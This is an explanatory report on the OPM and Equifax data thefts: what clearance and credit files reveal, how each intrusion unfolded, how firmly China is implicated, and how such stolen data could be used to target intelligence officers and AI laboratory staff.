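# The OPM and Equifax data thefts and their use in targeting people, from intelligence officers to AI lab staff

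## What was stolen and why spies would want it

The OPM and Equifax data thefts are two of the largest known thefts of personal records from American institutions. Between 2012 and 2015, intruders copied files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's personnel records and at that time also oversaw most of its background checks for security clearances. In 2017, intruders copied identifying details of about 145 million Americans from Equifax, one of three national credit reporting agencies. US officials blame China for both thefts. Two Chinese organisations appear throughout this report: the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence service, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), its armed forces.

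Both thefts took bulk personal data, meaning records on very many people taken together rather than individually. Thieves usually want such records for fraud, but that explanation fitted the OPM theft badly from the start. *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, a July 2015 Congressional Research Service briefing, noted that none of the data seemed to have reached criminal markets, and that sellers who claimed to have it were passing off records from other thefts. Some observers took this as a sign of espionage. The files' usefulness to a spy service depends on what the government had collected and why.

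### The security clearance

A security clearance is a federal agency's judgment that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information. The three levels are confidential, secret and top secret. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019, roughly a third of them at top secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). To read a particular document, the holder must also need it for their job.

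To get a clearance, a candidate needs a sponsoring agency, which must first decide that the post requires access to secrets. The candidate fills in a questionnaire called Standard Form 86, or SF-86. Investigators then check the answers against records and interview people who know the candidate. An adjudicator, who must be a federal employee, weighs the results under thirteen guidelines, which include foreign influence, sexual behavior, money, alcohol and drugs. Those who pass remain under review. This used to mean a new investigation every few years, but agencies now increasingly rely on automated record checks. The background investigation file consists of the SF-86 and what investigators add to it. OPM's databases held so much because it oversaw about 95 percent of these investigations until 2019. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which investigates its own people, was among the exceptions.

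The July 2008 version of the form, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2008), has seventeen pages of questions. Applicants list every address of the past seven years, or ten for the most thorough kind of investigation, and for recent addresses they name someone who knew them there. They give the birth date, citizenship and current address of parents, siblings, children and parents-in-law. They name foreigners to whom they or their spouse are "bound by affection, influence, and/or obligation", and say how and how often they are in touch. They also list foreign bank accounts, foreign property and trips abroad.

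Applicants also answer questions on the form about mental health treatment in the last seven years (with exceptions for some marital, family and grief counselling, and for adjustment after combat), arrests (even if a court has sealed the record), illegal drugs, and drinking that has hurt their work or relationships. Sixteen questions about money cover bankruptcy, unpaid taxes, defaulted loans, eviction, garnished wages and whether gambling has ever caused financial problems.

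Lying on the form is a felony that carries up to five years in prison. For the drug questions, the government also promises not to use a truthful answer as evidence in a later criminal case against the applicant. It wants applicants to disclose embarrassing facts because of the risk of blackmail. The executive order that governs clearances requires, among other qualities, freedom from "potential for coercion", and a secret is useful to a blackmailer only while someone who matters does not know it. Robert Knake's *The OPM Hack*, a 2015 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the example of an applicant who admits past drug use and still gets the clearance. After that, nobody can threaten to tell the government. Under current practice, adjudicators may count voluntary disclosure, and a lack of potential for pressure, in an applicant's favour, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant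 Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026).

The protection covers only a threat to tell the employer, not a threat to tell a spouse, a parent or a newspaper, and anyone who steals the file has a list of what the applicant found hardest to admit. Some people with such admissions on file will have gone on to hold clearances. Knake thinks there are few of them, because he believes that trouble with money or romantic affairs quickly disqualifies an applicant. The official guidance is less strict than that. The Congressional Research Service states that adverse information does not automatically lead to a denial, and Walsh and colleagues describe a review of the whole person in which very few facts disqualify anyone outright.

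### The credit file

A credit file records how a person has handled borrowed money. Agencies such as Equifax compile it from reports by banks, card companies and debt collectors, and sell it to lenders, landlords and others deciding whether to trust someone with money. It begins with the person's name, former names, date of birth, Social Security number, present and past addresses, and sometimes an employer. It then lists each loan and card, with the limit, balance and month-by-month payment history, followed by debts in collection, any bankruptcy, and a log of who has asked to see the file.

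In such a file, credit cards at their limit and a run of missed payments show that a person is short of money, often before colleagues or family know. The addresses show which cities the person moved to during their career. Joint loans and shared addresses suggest who lives with whom. The file does not include the person's salary or the reason they are short of money.

The US government treats credit records as evidence about character. The SF-86 includes a release that lets investigators get information from credit bureaus, and in the 2016 edition, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management warns applicants that a freeze on their credit file may leave the investigation unfinished.

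The accounts cited here do not show that the Equifax intruders took 145 million complete credit histories. The Associated Press (2020) listed names, addresses, Social Security and driver's license numbers "and other data". William Barr, attorney general when the charges came, spoke more loosely of stolen "credit and other information". Brewminate, an online magazine, reproduced his remarks alongside a mention of credit card numbers for some 200,000 people. None of these accounts mentions payment histories. A Social Security number and an address still help with record linkage, which means deciding which records in separate files belong to the same person. But the OPM files are more reliable evidence of who was in debt.

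### The two hauls side by side

According to the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, hackers stole the background investigation records of 21.5 million people, including 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and live-in partners. A separate theft took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. All but about 600,000 of them were also in the first group, so the two thefts affected roughly 22.1 million people in total. About 5.6 million of the records included fingerprints.

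Those totals leave out most of the relatives, friends and referees whom applicants named on the form. OPM reasons that the details about them are often no more than an online directory would give, which is a sensible view of the identity theft risk. But an intelligence officer could use the same details to learn which cleared Americans have a mother in Shanghai, and where she lives.

The totals may also be incomplete. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee investigated for a year and traced the first signs of the intruders to 2012. They concluded that OPM's network logs were too poor to establish everything that had left the network, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

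| | OPM | Equifax |
|---|---|---|
| Years | First traces 2012, discovery 2015 | 2017 |
| Holder | Federal personnel agency | Private credit reporting agency |
| People | About 22.1 million | About 145 million |
| Kinds of data | Clearance questionnaires, findings from investigators' interviews, fingerprints, personnel records | Names, addresses, Social Security and driver's license numbers, some card numbers |
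| Accused | China | Four named members of the PLA |
| Authority for the accusation | Statements by named officials: James Clapper (2015), William Barr (2020) | Federal indictment, announced February 2020 |

The last two rows cover attribution, meaning the claim that a particular state or group carried out an intrusion and the evidence for it. In June 2015 Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the OPM theft. China called such claims neither responsible nor scientific, but the Congressional Research Service noted that it did not explicitly deny the theft. The Service thought criminal charges were unlikely because Washington regards stealing government files for intelligence purposes as something all states do. Clapper said that if the United States had the same chance, "I don't think we'd hesitate for a moment". In the Equifax case, the U.S.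 Department of Justice brought nine counts against four men who it says are members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute.

These accusations differ in strength. A conviction means a court has tested the evidence. An indictment commits prosecutors to a specific account they say they can prove, but it remains an accusation. Statements by named officials are weaker, and statements by anonymous officials are weaker still. Much of what the public knows about the *use* of the stolen data comes from these two kinds of statements.

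### Three uses

A foreign service could use the files for counterintelligence, which means detecting, blocking or exploiting another state's spying. Many intelligence officers abroad work under official cover, posing as diplomats or other officials. If China holds OPM's records on everyone who works for the State Department, it can compare them with the list of Americans at an embassy. A "diplomat" who is on the embassy's list but not in the records may be a CIA officer, since the CIA does its own vetting. Chinese officers can then watch whom that person meets. Knake describes this scenario but doubts it, because commentators worked out the trick within a week and the CIA should have guarded against it long before. He adds that it could not expose officers who work without official cover. Fingerprints can also reveal the true identity of someone who travels under a false name, and they cannot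 be replaced.

The second use is recruitment, which means persuading someone with access to secrets to hand them over knowingly, usually for money or out of belief or grievance. Senator Ben Sasse wrote in 2015 that China might now own "the largest spy-recruiting database in history". The files help with targeting, which means choosing a person to watch, approach or pressure, and preparing to do so. A recruiter needs to know who has access and who might be willing. The questionnaire lists a person's job and clearance history, which show access, and debts, which may suggest willingness. Personnel records add performance ratings, and a run of poor ones may mark a disappointed employee.

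Spies can also seek these secrets by threatening a person or their family. In its 2015 briefing, the Congressional Research Service raised the possibility of pressuring officials through their personal weaknesses or their relatives abroad. The admissions on the SF-86 could reveal those weaknesses, and its list of relatives could identify family members to target.

To identify undercover officers by their absence from a list of government employees, an intelligence service needs the complete list, because any real employee missing from its copy would become a false suspect. The personal details hardly matter for this. For recruitment or coercion, one good file is enough if it is still accurate. Files become less useful for this over the years as debts are paid and marriages end, although fingerprints and siblings' names remain useful.

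### The dispute, and why it now reaches AI laboratories

Informed people disagree about whether a state can use millions of stolen files against individuals, and about whether China has done so. The House Republicans wrote that the intelligence value of the background files "cannot be overstated", as quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016). According to MeriTalk, Barr said in 2020 that such thefts can feed "intelligence targeting packages". Knake answers that the United States knows what it lost and can adjust, and that blackmail has rarely produced spies. He had earlier doubted, in *Data Breach at the Office of Personnel Management*, that China was behind the OPM theft. When the Equifax charges were announced in February 2020, the FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, said there was no indication so far that anyone had used that data,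 including against US officials. His remark covers only the Equifax theft and what the FBI had seen by then. Use would be hard to detect, because people approached by a foreign intelligence officer seldom learn how they were chosen. But that argument can excuse any absence of evidence, so a claim that China has exploited the files has to rest on documented cases.

Staff at AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, also have access to secrets that a rival state may want, including the trained models and the unpublished methods behind them. Any of them could become an insider, someone who misuses authorised access, willingly or under threat. Most are private employees who have never filled in an SF-86, so OPM's stolen files would mainly cover those who once served in the military, worked for the government or did cleared contract work. The Equifax theft affected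 more people, whom Barr, in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, put at "nearly half of all American citizens". But an engineer who is 26 in 2026 was 17 at the time of that theft and probably had no credit file, and a researcher who moved to the United States in 2020 is unlikely to appear in either set of stolen data.

These companies can make little use of the clearance system. Only a federal agency can start the process, and only for work that requires classified access. With rare exceptions, the applicant must be a US citizen. A laboratory can run its own background checks, but it cannot make lying on its questionnaire a felony or promise that truthful answers won't be used in a criminal trial. An employee with a gambling debt, or with parents whom a foreign government could pressure, may therefore have told nobody at work.

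## How the security-clearance files left OPM, 2012 to 2015

The fullest public account of the OPM theft is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, rejected the report, mostly over who was to blame, but both parties agree that the intruder who took the files used a contractor's login. Federal investigators had drawn up a separate timeline in July 2015. A leaked copy, described in the trade publication FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), matches the House report on when the background and personnel files were taken.

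The House staff distinguished two intruders, Hacker X1 and Hacker X2, either of whom may have been a team. X1 took technical manuals before OPM expelled them in May 2014. OPM did not detect X2, who took the files on people, until April 2015.

### The manuals

The first known access to OPM's network dates to July 2012, based on malware that investigators found in 2015, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). A committee staffer told Nextgov that the government will probably never learn what data the intruders touched in the following 17 months or so, because OPM kept too few logs. Network logs record which machines connected to which, and when, so OPM could have used them to spot strange transfers as they happened and to work out afterwards what had been taken. OPM did not begin logging traffic in and out of the system that handles clearance applicants'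 files until March 2014.

On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, warned OPM that data was leaving its network. A third party, not OPM, had noticed this. X1 had been active for months by then, and the first evidence connected with the theft of technical documents dates from November 2013. While OPM was responding to the warning, X1 copied documents about the systems that held the background files. Someone who worked on the response told the House Oversight Committee that such documents could contain account names, machine names and network addresses. An intruder who has these details needs less of the trial and error that might expose them. According to SecurityWeek's *Leadership, Not Technology, Blamed for Huge OPM Breach*, the House staff only suspected that X2 later used the documents.

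### Watching X1 while X2 came in

OPM and US-CERT decided to watch X1 before acting. An agency that expels an intruder at once learns little about what they were after and may miss other ways in that they have prepared, but waiting lets the intruder keep working. By late May X1 was getting close to the background files, as the security news site Krebs on Security (2016) recounts, and had loaded keyloggers onto several database administrators' workstations. A keylogger records everything a person types, including passwords, so X1 might soon have been able to open the databases as an administrator. Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of IT security operations, said that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone", CBS News reported. On 27 May OPM carried out a plan it called the Big Bang. Staff shut down servers and cleaned the infected machines, according to The Register (2016).

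They were confident that they had removed X1, and the House staff did not dispute it. But X2 had logged in twenty days earlier, on 7 May, posing as an employee of KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that did background investigations. X2 installed PlugX malware and set up a backdoor, a hidden way of returning to the network. The monitoring that OPM had improved because of X1 did not detect this.

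When X2 got in, 99 percent of OPM's users could reach its network with a password alone. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a government identity card, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Federal agencies had long been under orders to use it. The House staff argued that OPM could have "significantly delayed or mitigated" the theft by fully introducing it once the agency knew that hackers wanted the background files. X2 logged in 48 days after US-CERT's warning. That was little time to equip the whole agency, but perhaps enough to equip the smaller group of people who logged in from outside.

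The House staff wrote that two-factor remote login, which OPM adopted in early 2015, would have "precluded continued access by the intruder". This may overrate the control, because a second factor helps most before the first break-in. X2 already had a backdoor by early 2015, and the fingerprint data left the network in late March.

### The contractors

The use of a KeyPoint login is one of the better-documented facts in the case. Katherine Archuleta, then OPM's director, testified to a Senate committee that the adversary had used "a compromised KeyPoint user credential" to enter the network. Cummings read her words aloud the next day at a House hearing, as recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015). Dark Reading reported that Wagner later told House investigators the stolen details were for OPM's virtual private network, which lets someone outside the building work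 as if they were inside it. X2 could then move around the network looking like a legitimate contractor.

Nobody has explained publicly how X2 got the password. The federal timeline that FCW obtained lists the "method of credential acquisition unknown". This may be partly because KeyPoint kept too few logs. Cummings complained at the hearing that the company apparently lacked the logs to show how much data thieves had taken from it. If KeyPoint had noticed the loss and told OPM in time, OPM could have closed this route by cancelling one account.

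In December 2014 OPM said it would warn 48,439 federal workers about a breach at KeyPoint, but that it had "no conclusive evidence" that sensitive information had left the company's system, according to Krebs on Security (2015). The House staff also found that someone had put malware on a KeyPoint web server on 5 June 2014, a month after X2's first login at OPM.

Hackers had also broken into USIS, another company that did background checks, through a flaw in SAP business software. That breach became public in August 2014. USIS offered credit monitoring to 27,000 Department of Homeland Security employees, but government security experts privately told congressional staff that this number was "a floor — not a ceiling", Cummings later said in remarks published by Federal News Network. He waited seven months for the company's answers, which arrived two nights before the June 2015 hearing. In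 them, USIS added immigration agencies, the intelligence community and the Capitol Police to the list of affected bodies.

After the USIS breach, OPM suspended its work with the company, and KeyPoint took over the background checks. The change gave little protection. Officials date the first intrusions at the two companies to the same month, according to Nextgov's *Timeline* (2015), and X2 was already inside OPM under a KeyPoint employee's name. The official accounts name only KeyPoint as the way into OPM, but USIS held the same kind of information about the same kind of people, so a spy service had more than one place to look for it.

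### Background files, personnel records, fingerprints

Once inside the network, X2 still needed accounts with higher privileges to reach the background files, and acquired them within weeks. In June 2014 X2 opened a remote desktop session, which lets a user operate a computer from a distance, and reached servers that supported background investigations. X2 probably reached OPM's mainframe in the same month. It began copying the files on 3 July and continued into August. On 29 July X2 registered the web address opmlearning.org, which might have looked like a staff training site to anyone glancing at the traffic, and used it to control its malware.

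OPM lacked internal barriers that could have slowed this. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, compared the federal network to a school without hall passes, where nobody questions a person who has got past the front door. His committee recommended a "zero trust" design, which trusts users inside the network no more than those outside it. X2 would then have had to prove an identity again at each sensitive server. Someone with an administrator's stolen credentials might still have passed some of those checks, but each check would have been another chance to detect the intrusion.

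The loss was so large partly because OPM kept old files on a live network. At the June 2015 hearing, Chaffetz asked why it kept the questionnaires of people it was not currently investigating there. This let X2 take some fourteen years of files in one summer, and OPM tells anyone who went through a background investigation in 2000 or later that the theft very probably affected them. OPM needed old files within reach because agencies reinvestigated clearance holders every few years, but it could have stored closed cases offline and retrieved them when a reinvestigation came up. Offline storage would not have kept X2 out, but it would have left far less to steal.

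Critics also asked why OPM had not encrypted the data. Archuleta, citing the advice of security experts, replied that encryption would not have helped because the intruders had stolen privileged accounts and could decrypt whatever those accounts could read. Her point holds for stolen accounts, since a database that decrypts records for an administrator also decrypts them for anyone logged in as one. Encryption does protect the data on a stolen disk.

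The stolen data included the user names and passwords that applicants had used to fill in their forms online. OPM advised people who had used the same password elsewhere to change it. Some also worried that the intruders might have altered records as well as copying them. A source in US intelligence asked the journalist behind Krebs on Security whether the intruders could have granted clearances to people they had already recruited. He wrote in 2016 that he had never heard a good answer. The public accounts contain no evidence that this happened, but OPM's logs were so poor that it would have had trouble ruling it out.

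That July, press reports forced OPM to acknowledge X1's intrusion. The agency said X1 had taken no personally identifiable information, but did not mention that the stolen documents described the background investigation systems. At the time, OPM did not know that X2 was copying the security-clearance files.

In October X2 moved into a Department of the Interior data centre that housed OPM's personnel records and was connected to OPM's network. On 15 December X2 copied the records of 4.2 million people. The month before, OPM's inspector general had reported that the agency had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, and that auditors could not tell whether it had a programme to scan them for weaknesses.

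The inspector general had also advised Archuleta to consider shutting down 11 of OPM's 47 computer systems because they were running without a valid security authorisation. She told the House hearing that a shutdown would have stopped pension payments and new clearances. By then, she said, all but one of the systems had an extension or a limited authorisation. An authorisation is a formal approval that does not itself block intruders, but somebody has to assess a system's security before signing it.

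The intruders took the fingerprints last. On 3 March 2015 they registered another address for controlling their malware, made to look like a Washington news site, and they appear to have taken the prints of 5.6 million people on or around 26 March. Better detection might have prevented the theft. Wagner had recommended a product from the security firm Cylance after the March 2014 warning, SecurityWeek reported, but OPM's leaders did not deploy it until they discovered X2 a year later. Many detection tools compare files with a list of known malware, but Cylance's examined a file's structure for signs that it was malicious, so it could catch malware that nobody had seen before.

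### How OPM found X2

In December 2014 OPM installed a tool that decrypts encrypted traffic leaving the network so that staff can inspect it. On 15 April 2015 the tool led staff to an unfamiliar security certificate and to traffic with opmsecurity.org, a domain registered a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. Brendan Saulsbury, an engineer working for OPM under contract, traced the traffic to a file disguised as part of McAfee's antivirus software, which OPM did not use. Saulsbury told investigators that he was then certain the file was malware.

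His testimony appears in a May 2016 letter that Cummings wrote on the letterhead of the House Oversight Committee (2016) to settle who deserved credit for finding the malware. Press reports had credited CyTech Services, which demonstrated its product at OPM on 21 April 2015 and detected the malware. The emails and interviews in the letter show that OPM's own staff and contractors had found it five or six days earlier.

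Einstein, the intrusion detector that the Department of Homeland Security runs for federal agencies, played a smaller part. It looks for the signatures of known threats, so it could not recognise X2's malware until OPM supplied the details. After US-CERT loaded them on 17 April, analysts realised that the personnel records were also at risk, and six days later they found traces of the December theft in old traffic records. The Congressional Research Service (2015) credits Einstein with part of the detection, which is fair if that means uncovering the December theft rather than first detecting the malware.

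According to the federal timeline, OPM had removed the intruders by 24 April and confirmed on 30 April that the malware was gone. A former Homeland Security official who read the document thought this was rather quick, and told FCW that it is easier to be sure malware is gone than to be sure hackers are. OPM publicly announced the theft of the personnel records on 4 June and of the background files on 9 July.

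### The blame

House Republicans concluded that the theft was preventable and blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", citing warnings from OPM's inspector general that went back to 2005. The appendix to their report gives White House budget office figures for cybersecurity spending at 24 agencies in the 2015 fiscal year. OPM spent the least, at $7 million, while the Department of Agriculture spent $83 million. Archuleta had testified that OPM put nearly $70 million into new security controls over 2014 and 2015, so the two OPM figures must measure different things.

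Democrats on the House Oversight Committee thought their colleagues had blamed the contractors too little. Their *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) criticizes weak security requirements in government contracts and unfair attacks on Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, whose tools had detected X2 when the intelligence agencies had noticed nothing. The two explanations are compatible, because X2 needed both a password from a contractor and an agency that would accept a password alone.

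OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert, responded for the agency. In *Report on Cyber Intrusions at OPM*, Cobert (2016) wrote that OPM disagreed with "many aspects of the report", but she did not say which, and she did not contest the sequence of events. Most of her reply lists later improvements, beginning with multi-factor login for everyone who uses OPM's systems. The House staff complained that OPM had sent them heavily blacked-out documents until the committee issued a subpoena in February 2016, and that it had returned CyTech's equipment with the contents deleted. The deletion may have destroyed some evidence about the response in April 2015.

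### Why the totals do not add up

The background files covered 21.5 million people and the personnel records covered 4.2 million, with 3.6 million people in both. OPM gave the 3.6 million figure in an email to the news site FedScoop, according to a CyberScoop article.

The overlap is large because most federal employees have both kinds of record. Besides clearance files, the background databases held the SF-85 and SF-85P, shorter questionnaires that the government uses for jobs that do not require access to secrets. An ordinary civil servant could therefore appear in the background files without having applied for a clearance, so 21.5 million is not a count of people with access to secrets. Contractors, members of the armed forces and unsuccessful job candidates could also be in the background files, but OPM found no evidence that the theft of personnel records affected them.

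The fingerprint count changed for another reason: OPM had at first missed about four-fifths of the stolen sets. It reported the loss of about 1.1 million sets in July 2015 and later raised the figure to 5.6 million. The intruders were out of the network by the end of April, so both figures must describe the same theft. The total number of victims stayed at 21.5 million because it already included the people with prints on file.

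### Who did it

The technical case against China rests on linking the hackers to known groups. The House staff judged that X1 was probably the Axiom Group and X2 probably a group called Deep Panda, according to Federal News Network. They relied on the malware they found and on methods resembling those used in earlier break-ins that others had publicly linked to the same groups. Security companies, including Novetta and CrowdStrike, had tied both groups to China. This reasoning could be wrong because hackers can share or copy malware, and because an error in an earlier attribution carries over into every later case that relies on it. On the day he released the report, Chaffetz said only that the attack had come from overseas.

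FireEye, another security company, was "highly confident" that the hackers were Chinese. Its analysts cited the telecommunications equipment involved, the type of data stolen and backdoors that Chinese hackers commonly used. But Michael Oppenheim, who managed its intelligence operations, did not accuse the Chinese government and said only that the theft fitted Chinese interests. Technical traces can identify a group of hackers without showing who gave them orders. The choice of target is some evidence that a government was behind the theft, since few other buyers would want fourteen years of clearance files, and sellers on criminal markets did not seem to have them.

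American officials differed in how openly they blamed China. Unnamed officials blamed Beijing in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* on the day OPM announced the first theft. Susan Collins, a Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, did so publicly the next day. The White House spokesman would not promise that the government would ever name a culprit. When a questioner assumed China was guilty, Admiral Michael Rogers, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's electronic spying service, replied, "You've put an assumption in your question". Defense One's *NSA Chief* contrasted his answer with the unnamed officials' account and with how quickly the same agencies had blamed North Korea for an attack on the film company Sony. But Rogers also said that the agencies were still working on attribution, and his refusal to discuss a conclusion did not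 mean he rejected it. Clapper called China the leading suspect that same month. Among outside experts, Knake was an early doubter.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, dismissed the charge as "habitual slander" and pointed to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying. Beijing did not explicitly deny the charge in its first responses. By September 2016, however, *U.S. personnel management hack* (2016), a news agency report carried by Lincoln Daily News, stated that US intelligence officials had linked the Chinese government to both OPM breaches and that Beijing denied it.

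Prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with the OPM theft itself, and no court has examined the evidence against China.

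## How Equifax lost its credit records in 2017, and the case against four Chinese officers

Investigators could reconstruct the Equifax theft more fully than the OPM theft, because Equifax had logged the intruders' commands and the intruders did not tamper with the logs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Data Protection* (2018) in August of that year. The report relies on documents and interviews from Equifax and on the findings of the company's security consultant. GAO did not verify Equifax's security controls itself. Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee published the *Equifax Report* (2018) in December. Equifax complained of "significant inaccuracies" in that report, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). The criminal charges of 2020 cover the same weeks and add claims about who was responsible.

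### The unpatched portal

Equifax ran a website where people could dispute mistakes in their credit reports and upload supporting documents. The site used Apache Struts, a common free software package for building web applications. On 7 March 2017, Apache announced that some versions of Struts had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a server. US-CERT, the Homeland Security team that had warned OPM in 2014, sent a notice about it the next day.

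Equifax forwarded the notice to its systems administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and didn't include the people who should have updated the portal. A week after the announcement, the company scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the portal.

On 10 March unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems, found the vulnerable server and confirmed that they could run commands on it. They took no data. Equifax officials told GAO that the later theft was a separate incident, and nobody has publicly identified the people behind the March intrusion. They may have been the same group testing a way in, or they may have had nothing to do with the theft. Prosecutors left the question open by saying the conspiracy began on an unknown date no later than 13 May.

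### From one website to 51 databases

On 13 May intruders used the flaw to install web shells, scripts that let someone control a server remotely. The portal used three databases. Over several weeks the intruders learned how Equifax organised its data, counted the records and looked at samples.

The intruders' searches led them to a store of personal information that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords. With these they could open another 48 databases unrelated to consumer disputes. Equifax had no internal barriers between the two groups of databases, a weakness it shared with OPM. It also set no limit on how often an account could query a database. The intruders ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data. This was many more than normal business required, so a limit might have exposed the theft even if every other alarm had failed.

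According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), the intruders saved their results in temporary files, then compressed and split the files before downloading them. In one case they cut an archive into 600-megabyte pieces and moved them to a server in the Netherlands. They then deleted the archives from Equifax's machines. The pieces looked like ordinary traffic because they travelled over encrypted web connections.

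Prosecutors say the intruders used about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries to disguise their location. They got the servers outside China through resellers, companies that rent computing capacity from one provider and lease it to someone else. An investigator who traces such a server to its owner must go through at least one more company to find the customer. The intruders also set at least one server to wipe its logs every day.

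### The expired certificate

Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential that systems use to prove their identity, to read encrypted traffic. The certificate had expired, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected.

The official accounts disagree about when the certificate expired. GAO puts it about ten months before the breach, in the summer of 2016. A summary of the congressional findings, the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), gives 19 months without a renewal, which puts the expiry around the end of 2015 at the latest. On either date, the certificate expired before the attack began, so the device could not inspect the intruders' encrypted traffic at any point in the attack. The House staff also found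 that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring domains critical to its business.

On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks discovered the fault. After Equifax replaced the certificate, the administrator saw commands that were not part of normal operations. The attack had by then lasted about 76 days. OPM had found its intruder in a similar way, using a recently installed tool that decrypts outgoing traffic. Equifax already owned such a tool but had let it stop working.

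Equifax blocked the internet addresses behind the commands. The House Oversight Committee reported that the next day Equifax saw suspicious traffic from another address, owned by a German internet provider and leased to a Chinese one. Equifax took the portal offline, and the attack ended. On 2 August it hired the security firm Mandiant and contacted the FBI.

Equifax disclosed the theft on 7 September and said it affected 143 million consumers. GAO's report later put the number at 145.5 million, and the House staff's report put it at 148 million. Prosecutors later said the theft affected 145 million, and that it also included at least 10 million driver's license numbers and the details of nearly a million people in Britain and Canada.

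The House staff called the theft "entirely preventable". Updating the portal would certainly have closed this way in, and separating the databases would have limited the damage. Computer Weekly's *Chinese military personnel accused of Equifax hack* summarises harsher claims from shareholders who sued the company. They alleged that Mandiant had warned Equifax about unpatched systems in March 2017 and that the company stifled a broader review. The shareholders were seeking damages, but the failures Equifax itself described to GAO are serious even without their claims.

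### The indictment

A grand jury in Atlanta charged four men in a nine-count indictment that prosecutors filed under seal on 28 January 2020 and announced on 10 February. The indictment identifies Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei as Beijing residents and members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute, but does not give their ranks.

| Count | Charge | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to commit computer fraud | Agreeing to break into Equifax's computers and damage them |
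| 2 | Intentional damage to protected computers | Sending malicious code and commands to Equifax |
| 3 | Unauthorised access | Taking information to further economic espionage |
| 4 | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | Agreeing to steal trade secrets for the benefit of China and the PLA |
| 5 | Economic espionage | Copying Equifax's database designs and the data compiled in them |
| 6 | Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | Agreeing to obtain Equifax's property by deception, including stolen logins |
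| 7 to 9 | Wire fraud | Sending three database commands from a Swiss server on 5, 6 and 7 July 2017 |

The evidence prosecutors describe is mainly internet addresses and dates. They allege that most of the 9,000 queries came from two addresses in China that connected directly to Equifax's network. The direct connections are surprising, because the accused supposedly took great care to hide behind servers elsewhere. They may have grown careless, or trusted encryption to hide what they were doing. A defence lawyer would point out that an address identifies a machine, which somebody else could have been controlling. GAO, writing about cyberattacks in general, warns that tracing an attacker's original address often produces misleading information.

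Prosecutors try to connect individual officers to particular machines. They allege that Wang repeatedly accessed two of the Chinese servers during the intrusion, and that between 20 and 22 July he used one of them to send commands to an Equifax database through a web shell. On 22 July a server in Singapore connected to the same web shell. Liu allegedly used that server on 30 July, the day Equifax shut the portal down. Xu allegedly scouted the portal from a third Chinese address earlier that month.

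The indictment names Wu first but describes no separate act by him. It attributes many of the other steps to an unnamed "conspirator". It also does not explain how investigators knew who was using each machine or established that the four men worked for the institute. Prosecutors do not have to disclose such evidence in an indictment, and some of it may be secret. Barr said the investigation had taken two years and that his department had worked with other countries to obtain evidence held abroad. That evidence may include records from the rented servers, though he did not say so.

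A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and needs to find only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the charges, states that the defendants are presumed innocent. No court has tested the case, and a trial is unlikely unless the men travel abroad, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. The accusation is still firmer than the one over OPM, because it identifies people, dates and machines, details that a defence could challenge.

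### China's answer

The day after the announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said that the Chinese government, its military and their personnel never engage in cyber theft of trade secrets, according to *China says it never engages in cyber theft after U.S. charge* (2020), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. AP described this as a denial of any involvement in hacking. Geng's statement about trade secrets doesn't literally cover the theft of personal data for intelligence purposes, but he also said that China opposes cyberattacks of any kind, so his wording shouldn't be read as a concession.

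He accused the United States of large-scale hacking and surveillance. Three weeks later Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, published what it called evidence that the CIA had been hacking Chinese targets since 2008. James Mulvenon, an author on Chinese industrial espionage, told Fortune that China was tired of seeing its hackers named and had decided to "give as good as we get". Fortune noted that the company had made basic mistakes about how the CIA is organised, but even an accurate report would not have rebutted the evidence about Equifax.

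### What the intruders wanted

By February 2019, some security specialists suspected that a foreign state had stolen the Equifax data for spying. Barr officially backed that theory, and named China, when he announced the charges. He described the Equifax theft as part of a series that included those from OPM, the Marriott hotel group and the health insurer Anthem. He said that the data had economic value and that the thefts "can feed" China's work on artificial intelligence tools "as well as the creation of intelligence targeting packages". He did not define a targeting package, but the term seems to mean a file that helps an intelligence service choose a person and plan how to approach them.

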